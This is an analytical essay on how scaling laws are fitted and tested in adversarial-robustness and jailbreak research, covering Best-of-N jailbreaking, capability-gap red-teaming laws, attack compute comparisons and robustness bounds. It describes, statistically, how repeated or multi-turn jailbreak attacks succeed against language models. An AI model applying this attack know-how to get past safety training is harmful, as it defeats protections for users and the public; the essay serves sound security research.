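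Even if its data cover a wide range, a paper also has to fit rival formulas to them. The standard reference on this is *Power-law distributions in empirical data* by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007). Their reasoning applies to security papers, but their exact tests don't carry over to most of them, because they studied distributions, such as how often cities of each size occur, rather than curves of one quantity against another. They fit the power law, check whether the data stray from it by more than chance would explain, and then compare it with alternatives. When they drew samples of 100 points from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and their test could not reject the power law for any of them at that sample size. They conclude that a straight line on such a plot is necessary but not sufficient for a power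 law.

A high R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, is poor evidence for a law, though many papers report it as such. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas that predict a language model's loss (its error at predicting text) from its size and its amount of training data. The best-known formula had an R² of 0.995, but its prediction error rose from 0.77 inside the fitted range to 2.46 far outside it. The paper's own formula reduced the error to 0.41 inside the range but only to 2.32 far outside it. In another comparison, which used an L-shaped selection of runs, a variant of the new formula raised R² from 0.995 to 0.996 but increased the error far outside the fitted range from 1.57 to 5.87.

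An easier check is to calculate the exponent separately for each part of the range. A power law has the same exponent throughout, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the exponent for repeated jailbreak attempts drifted from 0.1 to above 2.

### Uncertainty on the exponent

Even a developer who knew the power law was the right formula would not know its exponent precisely. With 500 prompts at each of the three points, the 95% confidence interval for the size of the exponent runs from about 0.19 to 0.45, so the predicted ASR at x = 1,000 ranges from about 2% to 10%. Spreading the three measurements from x = 1 to x = 100 instead would roughly halve the width of the confidence interval without extra prompts.

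Reported intervals can themselves be wrong, and this happened with the most influential scaling law in the field. It comes from the Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022. One of the study's three methods for splitting a computing budget fitted this formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited.

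Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original study's published plots and repeated the fit from its third method. The original estimates fitted the reconstructed data badly and disagreed with the study's other two methods. The confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while the original team probably ran fewer than 500. Since intervals usually shrink with the square root of the number of experiments, they were about 35 times too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, and that the paper had rounded its published parameters too much, which biased predictions made from them. Once these problems were corrected, the third method agreed with the other two.

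Neither mistake was in the experiments, which were large and carefully designed, so a reader who checked only the design would have missed both. People could find the errors because there were several estimates of the same quantity and because outsiders could recover the data, if only by measuring dots on a graph.

### Points held out and points left out

The most direct test of a scaling law is to fit it to some of the measurements and use it to predict the rest. If researchers hold out points at random, most lie between points that remain in the fit, so the test shows only that the curve is smooth. A law about large models has to predict the largest models when fitted only to smaller ones. Researchers also need to choose the formula before they look at the held-out points, because points that helped select the curve can no longer test it.

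Researchers often drop the smallest models from a fit as untypical, or failed runs, or one model family that behaves oddly. Some of these exclusions are legitimate. Clauset and colleagues note that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and recommend estimating a lower cut-off from the data. But a higher cut-off leaves fewer points, which makes a false power law harder to reject. A researcher who keeps raising the cut-off can usually get a line that looks straight. Readers can judge these choices only if the paper lists the dropped points, gives the rule for dropping them, and shows the fit with those points included.

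### Model size and robustness

Howe and colleagues covered a wider range of model sizes than most security studies. They used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, just over three powers of ten, and a second family, Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained most of the models to classify text, for instance as spam or not, and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the input. Researchers can score attacks on a classifier without subjective judgement.

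No single law related model size to robustness across tasks. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no apparent difference. A team that tested only film reviews could have published a smooth curve showing that larger models are safer.

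Attack success varied much more regularly with the attacker's computing power, rising smoothly for every model, task and attack. The study then measured how much compute the attacker needs to keep the ASR at 2% as the defender uses more for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples. On logarithmic axes the slope was below 1 for every model size, so when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could maintain the 2% ASR by less than doubling its own. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker could offset a hundredfold increase with a tenfold one.

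For larger models, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues infer that defence could eventually take less computing power than attack "if this trend continues". They are right to include the condition, because they are extrapolating how several fitted curves move, and errors in each curve carry over. Their appendix also gives a reason for doubt. On the spam task, larger Pythia models generally gave an attacker less return on extra computing power under one attack, but more under another. In one plot, the larger models appear to hold up better while the fitted line slopes the other way, and Howe and colleagues warn in the caption that "the fits can be deceiving".

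The paper also discloses that a bug sometimes made the code undercount the compute used to attack the largest Pythia model, which sits at the most influential end of the range. The team rescaled the estimate to match the other sizes. This is reasonable because all Pythia models trained on the same amount of data, so a fixed number of attack steps should use the same fraction of pretraining compute for each. But readers need to know that the corrected point now partly assumes the regularity that the plot displays.

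### A jailbreak law that became a trend

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) proposed a law for jailbreaks in which one language model attacks another. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The team removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part, then tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target, drawn from 27 models. They used two attack methods: one repeatedly rewrites a single request, and the other leads the target towards the harmful answer over several turns of conversation. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

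They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, and defined the capability gap as

gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

where a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, each as a fraction. The gap is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target is stronger. For each target they fitted a sigmoid that predicts the ASR from the gap. Success fell steeply once the target was the more capable of the two.

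This was a better test of a law than most because the team held out stronger targets, commercial reasoning models that outscored every attacker in the study. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family predicted the results on these targets well. However, the paper had fitted curves to several families, and it singles out Qwen2.5 as the one that "generalizes best". Choosing the best of several curves after seeing the held-out results makes a good prediction by luck more likely. A fair test of that choice would need another set of targets.

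The points left out matter even more. Three early Llama models resisted attackers that scored far higher than they did on the exam. The paper openly excludes them from the general trend, explaining that the exam is a poor measure of how well these models resist attack. That is probably true, but it narrows the law. If heavy safety training can make a weak model hard to break, the gap in exam scores predicts success only among targets with similar safety training, and a developer can't judge how safe a new model is from its exam score.

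The forecast about people goes furthest beyond the data. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human attacker by an exam score of 89.8% and predict that people will become steadily less effective as models improve. The strongest attacker in their experiments scored about 62%. Success stayed at or below 20% once the gap between attacker and target was below −3.5, but against a target that scores 85%, a gap that large means an attacker scoring under 15%. The target would have to score 99.7% for the human attacker to face the same gap. If even 1% of the exam's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 99% and the human attacker's gap cannot fall below about −2.4, so the formula would be predicting success at gaps the exam cannot measure.

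A second version of the study has more evidence, covering over 600 pairs and four attacks, but its title weakens the claim from "Scaling Laws" to "Scaling Trends". "Trend" is the better word for a relationship that holds for most of the tested models, has known exceptions, and relies on an exam as a proxy for two different skills.

### Computing power as a common scale for attacks

In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) compared four types of attack by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) each used. They fitted a saturating exponential to attack success as a function of FLOPs, across several model families, and used the curves to compare efficiency. Attacks that revise a prompt in ordinary language generally achieved more success per operation than those that optimise it mathematically.

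For that comparison, the curve only has to summarise the measured range, and a saturating exponential can do this without being a law. Forecasting success at a larger budget, however, depends on the ceiling C. At small budgets, the formula C(1 − e^(−kx)) is nearly a straight line with slope C × k. An experiment that stops well short of x = 1/k can estimate this product but not C itself, so ceilings of 40% and 90% would fit about equally well. A believable estimate of C needs measurements on the flat part of the curve. It also needs a stated mix of requests. Wang and colleagues found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm, so a test set with more misinformation requests would give a different curve.

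The horizontal axis can also be inaccurate. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also counts FLOPs, points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would register as an attack that uses zero FLOPs. Several strong attacks start from prompts prepared earlier, and the count leaves out that work. This error moves an entire curve sideways, so it can change which attack appears to need the least compute even when every curve fits perfectly.

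### A predicted ceiling for image classifiers

The boldest forecast among these papers is that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. Robust accuracy is the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack, and the standard test lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) made the forecast in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

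Their fits were thorough. They trained eight models, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million synthetic images, and extended the Chinchilla formula to account for image quality. They held out two of their seven image generators, and the formula accurately predicted the results for those two. They also reported that it fitted poorly when they included the lowest-quality images, and built a more complex formula that could handle them.

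However, the held-out results tested image quality, not scale. By the paper's compute formula, the runs in the fit used between about 2 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, a range of three powers of ten. The estimate of 10^30 FLOPs is more than nine powers of ten above the largest run.

The paper also compares three ways of fitting the data and says that all three suggest similar conclusions. They roughly agree on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, but they disagree on whether the loss has a limit. One of the three is a power law with no floor, and for one set of synthetic images it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOPs. The two formulas with a floor put it at 0.56 and 0.55 for the same images, so they rule out a loss of 0.50 with any amount of compute. As in the invented example, whether there is a limit depends on the choice of formula.

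Bartoldson and colleagues have separate evidence for the ceiling, which makes their case much stronger than the curve alone would. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best classifier got wrong. If people would get all of the other 7,371 right, as the classifier did, average human accuracy is 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer recognisably showed the original object. Of these, 39% clearly showed something else. No classifier should be expected to give the original label when it no longer fits the picture, which is a reason for a limit that doesn't depend on any formula.

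However, this evidence doesn't establish that the limit is 90%. There were only three observers, all from the team, and the attack had tailored the images to a single classifier. An attack on a different classifier would produce different images and perhaps a different share of invalid ones.

The estimate of 10^30 is less reliable than the ceiling, because human performance lies almost exactly at the predicted limit. Near a limit, a tiny change in the target or the floor greatly changes the computing power needed. In the table's second formula, where the floor is 15%, reducing the ASR to 16% takes about 180 units of computing power. If the floor were 15.5%, it would take about 560, and if it were 16%, no amount would be enough. It is fair to conclude from the CIFAR-10 result that matching human performance would take a very large amount of computing power, but the exponent of 30 has little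 meaning.

The best classifier in the paper reached 73.71%, a record at the time but much too low to test a ceiling at 90%. A score well above 90% on the unchanged test would refute the forecast, while slow progress between 70% and 90% would fit both a curve with a ceiling and a power law without one.

### Whether to publish rough laws early

Waiting for data across several powers of ten and a full set of held-out models has a drawback, because developers have to plan defences before anyone has trained the models those defences will protect. Howe and colleagues argue that testing today's models against today's attacks shows little about how larger models will withstand longer attacks, and that only trends can address this. A rough law also gives other researchers a specific claim to refute, unlike a plot without a formula.

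Early scaling laws have already been useful. The formulas of Bartoldson and colleagues indicated that the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, the team trained a model with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and gained about one percentage point. Chinchilla is an even better example. Its third fit was published with an error that stood for two years, yet *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its advice on how to divide compute still holds when the analysis is deliberately altered in a range of ways.

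In both cases the useful advice was about proportions, on which the different ways of fitting the data roughly agree. The objection to rough laws applies to forecasts of amounts far outside the range of the data, where a small error in the exponent can change the answer by a large factor. Suppose the developer in the example wants to know how much computing power would bring the ASR from 40% to 5%. Under the power law the answer is 8^(1/b), where b is the size of the exponent. The best estimate of b, 0.322, gives about 640 units, while the ends of its confidence interval, 0.45 and 0.19, give about 100 and about 57,000. Under two other formulas, 5% is out of reach.

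The objection is therefore a reason to publish the law with its interval, the rival fits and the raw measurements, rather than withhold it. A developer who sees only the estimate of 640 units may set a budget by it, but would run a larger experiment first if told that the figure could be anywhere between 100 and 57,000 if there is no floor.

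## Power laws that follow from averaging

A power law can come from the mix of items in a test set when no single item follows one. The best-studied case is repeated jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps trying until one attempt succeeds. For any one request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this chance over a set of requests often shrinks more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. The exponent then reflects how many very hard requests the set contains, so it is not a property of the model alone.

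### How exponentials add up to a power law

If each independent attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2, that chance is 80% after one attempt and about 0.00000002% after 100.

Prompts differ in difficulty, so the average failure over a test set is E[(1 − p)^N], where E means the average over prompts. A common way to describe the spread of p is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and a smaller a puts more prompts close to p = 0. Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N only changes b to b + N, which gives an exact answer:

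E[(1 − p)^N] = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and B(a, b) is Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). For large N the last bracket approaches N^(−a), so

average failure ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

This is a power law whose exponent depends only on a, while b affects only the constant in front. The table shows the average failure for one imaginary model on three sets of prompts.

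| Prompt set | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 2 | 80% | 13% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| a = 0.2, b = 2 | 91% | 44% | 28% | 17% |
| First set without prompts below p = 0.01 | 77% | 2.4% | Under 0.0001% | Practically zero |

After N attempts, nearly all prompts with p well above 1/N have been broken, and nearly all those with p well below 1/N remain unbroken. The average failure is therefore close to the share of prompts with p below 1/N. In the first set, 15% of prompts have p below 0.01, and 13% remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Similarly, 1.5% have p below 0.0001, and 1.3% remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

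The third set is the first with its hardest 15% of prompts removed. Since every remaining prompt has p of at least 0.01, the average failure rate can't exceed 0.99^N, so it falls at least exponentially and the power law disappears. The model is the same in all three rows, so the choice of prompts determines whether there is a power law and what its exponent is.

### The power law in repeated jailbreaking

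Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested an attack that resubmits randomly varied versions of a request. They used 159 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection and made up to 10,000 attempts on each in text and up to 7,200 as images or audio. In text, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For many of the models, the negative logarithm of the ASR followed a power law in the number of attempts.

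That quantity nearly equals the failure rate when the ASR is high. At an ASR of 95% it is 0.051 and the failure rate is 0.05, but at an ASR of 50% it is 0.69 and the failure rate is 0.50. The derivation above is about the failure rate, so it explains the later part of these curves better than the earlier part.

A power law fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR. Some curves also seemed to flatten at large N, which would suggest a limit to the attack. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening to their grading. The attack stopped on a request once the automatic grader counted a success, but human reviewers later rejected some of those successes.

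The exponent was similar for many of the models, while the constant in front varied a lot. The similar exponents may reflect the shared test set rather than a universal constant of language models, because every text model faced the same 159 requests. If one model's p is a tenth of another's on every request, the two have the same exponent and only the constant differs. With a = 0.5, the attacker would fail about 3.2 times as often on the safer model at every large N. We would therefore expect a shared exponent if the same requests are hard for the attacker on every model, even if some models are much safer than others.

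### Why the average follows a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained the pattern using the same jailbreak data, along with data on Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems repeatedly. In both cases, failure on each item fell exponentially with repeated attempts, but the average across items usually followed a power law.

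The average provably follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Under mild technical conditions, a power law in the average also implies this density near zero. The rest of the distribution doesn't affect the exponent. A Beta distribution is one of many that meet the condition, and a uniform distribution starting at zero gives an exponent of 1.

The theorem also accounts for an exception, which matches the third row of the table. Llama 3 8B broke faster than any power law in the original experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

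It is less clear why p has the right density near zero in so many test sets. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build benchmarks deliberately include a spread of difficulty. They also suggest selection bias, since researchers are more likely to notice and report a clean power law than a curve with no simple form. Neither conjecture involves anything inside a language model.

### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

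Knowing where the power law comes from makes it easier to forecast. A naive forecast would extrapolate from each request's success rate in 100 attempts to 1,000 attempts. It would treat a request with no successes as impossible to break, but if the request's true success rate per attempt is 0.5%, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break it.

SABER, a method by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoids this by fitting a Beta distribution to the success counts of all requests together. It then extends the measured failure rate from n attempts to N:

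failure at N = failure at n × (n/N)^a

If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and a is 0.5, for example, about 6.3% should survive 1,000.

The team tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini), three attack methods and two automatic judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts from a sample of 100. Across the 12 combinations, the mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive forecast. The largest error was 6.05 points, where the true ASR was 88.6%.

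The fitted exponents ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 on one set of requests, so the prompt set alone doesn't fix the exponent either. It also depends on the attack and the judge. For one attack on Llama, the exponent a was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other. Feng and colleagues say the fitted values are "not universal constants" and may change with the requests. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations.

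One mistake in their discussion could mislead a defender. They write that risk grows rapidly with more attempts when a is small, but in their formula a small a makes the failure rate fall slowly, so the attacker needs more attempts to reach a high ASR. In the table above, the attacker does far worse on the set with a = 0.2 than on the one with a = 0.5.

SABER's forecast errors also look smaller than they are when the ASR is close to 100%. In one combination, the true ASR at 1,000 attempts was 99.97% and the forecast was 99.71%, an error of 0.26 points. But the forecast failure rate was 0.29%, almost ten times the true rate of 0.03%. The error in the failure rate is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how many requests remain safe.

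The exponent describes a population of requests, so the precision of its estimate depends more on the number of requests than on the number of attempts per request. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of a was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. With real data, forecasts had a mean error of 2.1 points when based on 80 of the 159 requests and 2.9 points when based on 40. These smaller sets also came from HarmBench, so the results show that the law carries over to other samples from the same collection, but not to a different collection.

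### When the decline turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong enough attack changes the form of the curve. Without added adversarial text, the average failure after k attempts fell roughly as a power law, C × k^(−ν). With such text, it fell faster for weaker models and needed an extra factor:

average failure ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

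The experiments tested Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and other test sets, with the language model Mistral-7B as the judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from a power law under attack, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to one.

By a theorem, the extra factor depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the safest prompt has some fixed chance of breaking, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. In the example with no prompt below p = 0.01, μ is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and the exponential dominates after a few hundred attempts. Halder and colleagues therefore interpret the change as a sign that the attack has made even the safest prompts breakable.

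However, a test set of limited size can produce the same curve. It always has a hardest prompt, and once all the others have broken, the average failure rate is that prompt's exponential divided by the number of prompts. With 159 requests, each one counts for 0.6% of the average, so the set can't show a power law continuing much below that level. The failure rate of 1.3% in the first row of the table would amount to about two requests. The tenfold error in SABER's forecast occurred at failure rates below 0.6%, where a finite set should break faster than the fitted law predicts.

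*Escaping Alignment*, the 2026 study in which the exponent drifted, tested this explanation on 400 AdvBench prompts with up to 10,000 attempts each. Random subsets of different sizes each followed the common curve until their hardest prompt dominated the average. The exponential stage began later in larger subsets. Adding prompts should not have kept delaying this stage if it reflected a minimum chance of breaking that all prompts share.

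The judge also had a large effect on where the change began. For the smallest model tested, it began at about 100 attempts with a lenient judge. With a stricter judge, it did not begin within the experiment's 10,000 attempts, and extrapolating the fitted formula gives an estimate of about 20,000. People who checked a sample of the answers agreed with 14% of the lenient judge's positive verdicts and 79% of the stricter judge's.

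These results are consistent with the theorem of Halder and colleagues, which concerns an unlimited population of prompts, but they show that an exponential decline in a benchmark is weak evidence that the population has no nearly safe prompts. A stronger attack raises p for every prompt, including the hardest, so the exponential stage would start earlier in a finite set even if the population had nearly safe prompts. *Escaping Alignment* used random variations rather than the adversarial text of the earlier study. Repeating the subset test with that text would help separate the two explanations.

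The drifting exponent has a similar cause. *Escaping Alignment* finds that a log-normal distribution describes the spread of p across prompts better than a Beta distribution. A log-normal has fewer prompts with p extremely close to zero than any Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps growing with N instead of settling. When fitted to at most 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, the log-normal formula missed the failure rate by a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's Beta law missed it by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for another. A pure power law is therefore not exactly right here, but it is still useful for a rough forecast.

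### The same argument for altered images

An older claim of universality has a similar explanation. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose when an attacker changes each image by a small amount ε. For small ε, the loss grew as a power of ε, with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3 for the main attacks. This held for several image datasets, for models from simple linear classifiers to the best networks of the time, and for models trained to resist attacks. It even held for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels.

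A classifier gives each possible class a score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest score. To change the answer, the attack usually has to close the gap between the two highest logits. When ε is small, the attack narrows this gap by an amount proportional to ε, so it succeeds on images whose gap is smaller than some constant times ε. If the density of gaps near zero is positive and finite, the share of such images is also proportional to ε, which gives an exponent of 1.

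Almost any set of scores meets this condition. Cubuk and colleagues drew 10 random numbers 5 million times and found that the gap between the top two had essentially the same distribution near zero as in trained models. Their derivation assumes that logits are independent. Real logits aren't, but the main prediction still held.

The exponent still depends on the attack. An attack that pushes each image towards the class the model considers least likely gave exponents between 1.8 and 2.5. The range of ε is also narrow. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, the power law held for changes below 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This is smaller than the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and the standard CIFAR-10 test allows changes of 8 on the same scale.

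Within that range, a developer can't use the exponent to judge which model is safer, because nearly all models share it. Models differ in the constant, which depends on how many images have a small gap. When Cubuk and colleagues trained a model to be more confident, fewer images had small gaps and the model resisted attacks better, but the exponent stayed the same.

### Whether a statistical law is still a law

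A generic cause does not by itself count against a law. Gas pressure also comes from averaging, over the motion of molecules, and the gas laws are still valid. Knowing the cause makes the jailbreak law more credible, because we then have a reason to expect the curve to continue and know a condition under which it will fail. The law also predicts results outside the fitted range, as a scaling law must, and SABER's forecasts were off by no more than a couple of percentage points on average.

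The comparison with gases fails because people choose the prompts in a benchmark, and a different choice gives a different exponent. Physics fixes how fast molecules move at a given temperature, so a law measured in one laboratory holds in another. A developer who measured a = 0.5 on one collection of prompts and assumed it for another whose true value is 0.2 would expect 1.3% of the second collection to survive 10,000 attempts, when 17% would. Reducing that 17% to 1.3% would take about 4 billion attempts. The evidence in SABER comes from HarmBench alone and the main results of *Escaping Alignment* come from AdvBench alone, so neither paper supports applying an exponent measured on one collection to the other.

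We also can't tell from the power law whether every request eventually breaks. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack might succeed on any request, given enough attempts. A Beta distribution assumes this, because it gives no prompt a p of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which some share of requests never breaks, so the ASR levels off below 100%. Even 10,000 failures on a request show only that its p is probably below 0.03%, which is compatible with both versions.

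The average can be badly misleading for a single dangerous request. If the request's p is 0.0001, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is about 37%, compared with an average of 1.3% for the first prompt set in the table. A developer worried about that request needs an estimate of its p, which the exponent for the whole set does not give.

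## What a proved bound covers and what it assumes

A proof can establish a bound that repeated testing can't, but the bound is guaranteed only under the proof's assumptions. Suppose a spam filter gives each word between 0 and 2 points and blocks every message that scores above 10. Replacing one word lowers the score by at most 2 points, so a message that scores 17 still scores at least 11 and stays blocked whichever three words an attacker replaces.

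No experiment could refute this theorem, because it only describes what happens if the attacker replaces at most three words. Experiments are needed to show whether it applies to real spam. Readers can ask three questions about any bound of this kind, including the guarantees of certified defences.

- Do real systems meet the assumptions? A real spammer may rewrite the whole message.
- Does the bound rule anything out at realistic values? If most spam scores 12, three replacements can bring it down to 6, and the guarantee covers hardly any real messages.
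- Is the bounded quantity the security property that people care about? A filter that gave every word 2 points would be very hard to get past, but it would also block nearly all legitimate mail.

### The universal law of robustness

A model with about as many parameters as data points can usually fit every point exactly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that fitting the points smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions (for an image, the number of pixels).

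They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A low constant therefore limits what an attacker can achieve with a small change. For n data points and a model with p parameters, the law is, leaving out constants and logarithms:

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

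With 10,000 data points in 100 dimensions, a model with 10,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. The bound falls to 1 only when the model has a million parameters.

The law is universal in that it covers almost any kind of model and any training method, but it has four main conditions. One is that the labels contain noise, so that even the best possible prediction from the inputs would leave some error. Without noise, a small model might happen to contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly.

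The model must also fit the training data with an error below the noise level, which means it has memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training before this happens.

The bound assumes that the parameters are not extremely large, because a single enormous number can encode many functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of a huge set of random labels and is far smoother than the formula allows. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, has since removed this condition for a common class of two-layer networks, but the resulting bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

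The remaining condition, isoperimetry, requires any smooth function to take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. This holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, for Gaussian distributions, and for mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.

The proof uses isoperimetry to show that a smooth function is unlikely to fit random labels. If each data point is labeled −1 or 1 at random, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L has to output each value for about half of the n points. But the function is nearly constant, so it can't output both values often, and one of them has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance of fitting all the labels is therefore about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters of limited size contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This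 is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

The law shows that small models cannot be smooth, but it doesn't guarantee that large ones will be. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function that fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters, so a smooth fit exists at about the size their bound requires, though training may not find it. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stays fragile however many parameters it has.

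### The comparison with real images

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In those experiments, Madry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

Each image has 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million, which is much higher than the observed range. Because digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could, Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an "effective dimension" between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement to roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. This overlaps with the observed range and is closer to it than the older rule of one parameter per data point.

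They call the discussion "highly speculative" and themselves list the mismatches between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under attack. The theorem uses straight-line distance, while the attacks capped how much each pixel could change. The theorem also requires label noise, so they had to substitute the few per cent of digits that good models get wrong.

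The choice of effective dimension matters more than any of these, as the same calculation for the much larger ImageNet shows.

| Data set | Dimension used | Source of the dimension | Parameters needed (n × d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | Number of pixels | 47 million |
| MNIST | 15 to 150 | Bubeck and Sellke's assumed range | 0.9 to 9 million |
| MNIST | Slightly above 10 | Published estimates they cite | A little over 600,000 |
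| ImageNet | About 200,000 | Size of an image | 2.8 trillion |
| ImageNet | About 2,000 | Their assumption, two orders of magnitude smaller | 28 billion |
| ImageNet | About 40 | A published estimate they cite | 560 million |

Bubeck and Sellke predict from their law of robustness that a robust ImageNet model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so the law might explain why nobody had succeeded. But if ImageNet has 40 dimensions, as a published estimate suggests, some of those networks were already large enough. Bubeck and Sellke note that such estimates may be unreliable because tightly packed data behave as if they had more dimensions. Until someone measures the dimension used in the theorem, developers can't use the law to determine whether a particular network is too small.

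The comparison also leaves out the theorem's constants. Peter proves a version with explicit constants, in which the Lipschitz constant is at least (m/512) × √(nd/Q). Here m is how far the training error lies below the noise level, and Q is at least 3.8 times the number of parameters. For MNIST, even with all 784 dimensions and m at its maximum of 1, this bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than 50 parameters. A bound of 1 is trivial because the theory scales inputs to a length of about 1. Two inputs are therefore at most about 2 apart, so any function that outputs −1 at one and 1 at the other has a Lipschitz constant of about 1 or more.

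This calculation shows that the theorem rules out almost nothing at the scale of MNIST, so the MNIST figures test a rule of thumb suggested by the theorem. It doesn't show that the formula √(nd/p) is wrong, because constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible.

### How much depends on isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved two bounds that hold for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. One is of order √(n/p), which is below 1 for any model with more parameters than data points. The other is of order n^(1/d), which is about 1.01 for MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At these values, neither bound requires a steeper function than fitting two different labels does. The extra factor of d in the universal law therefore comes from its assumption about the data.

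Peter examined data that concentrate less tightly than isoperimetry requires. The original rate still holds if Q is at most 61 times the number of data points. For much larger models, the number of parameters that a smooth fit provably needs falls from about nd to about n√d. With 784 dimensions, that means 28 parameters per data point instead of 784.

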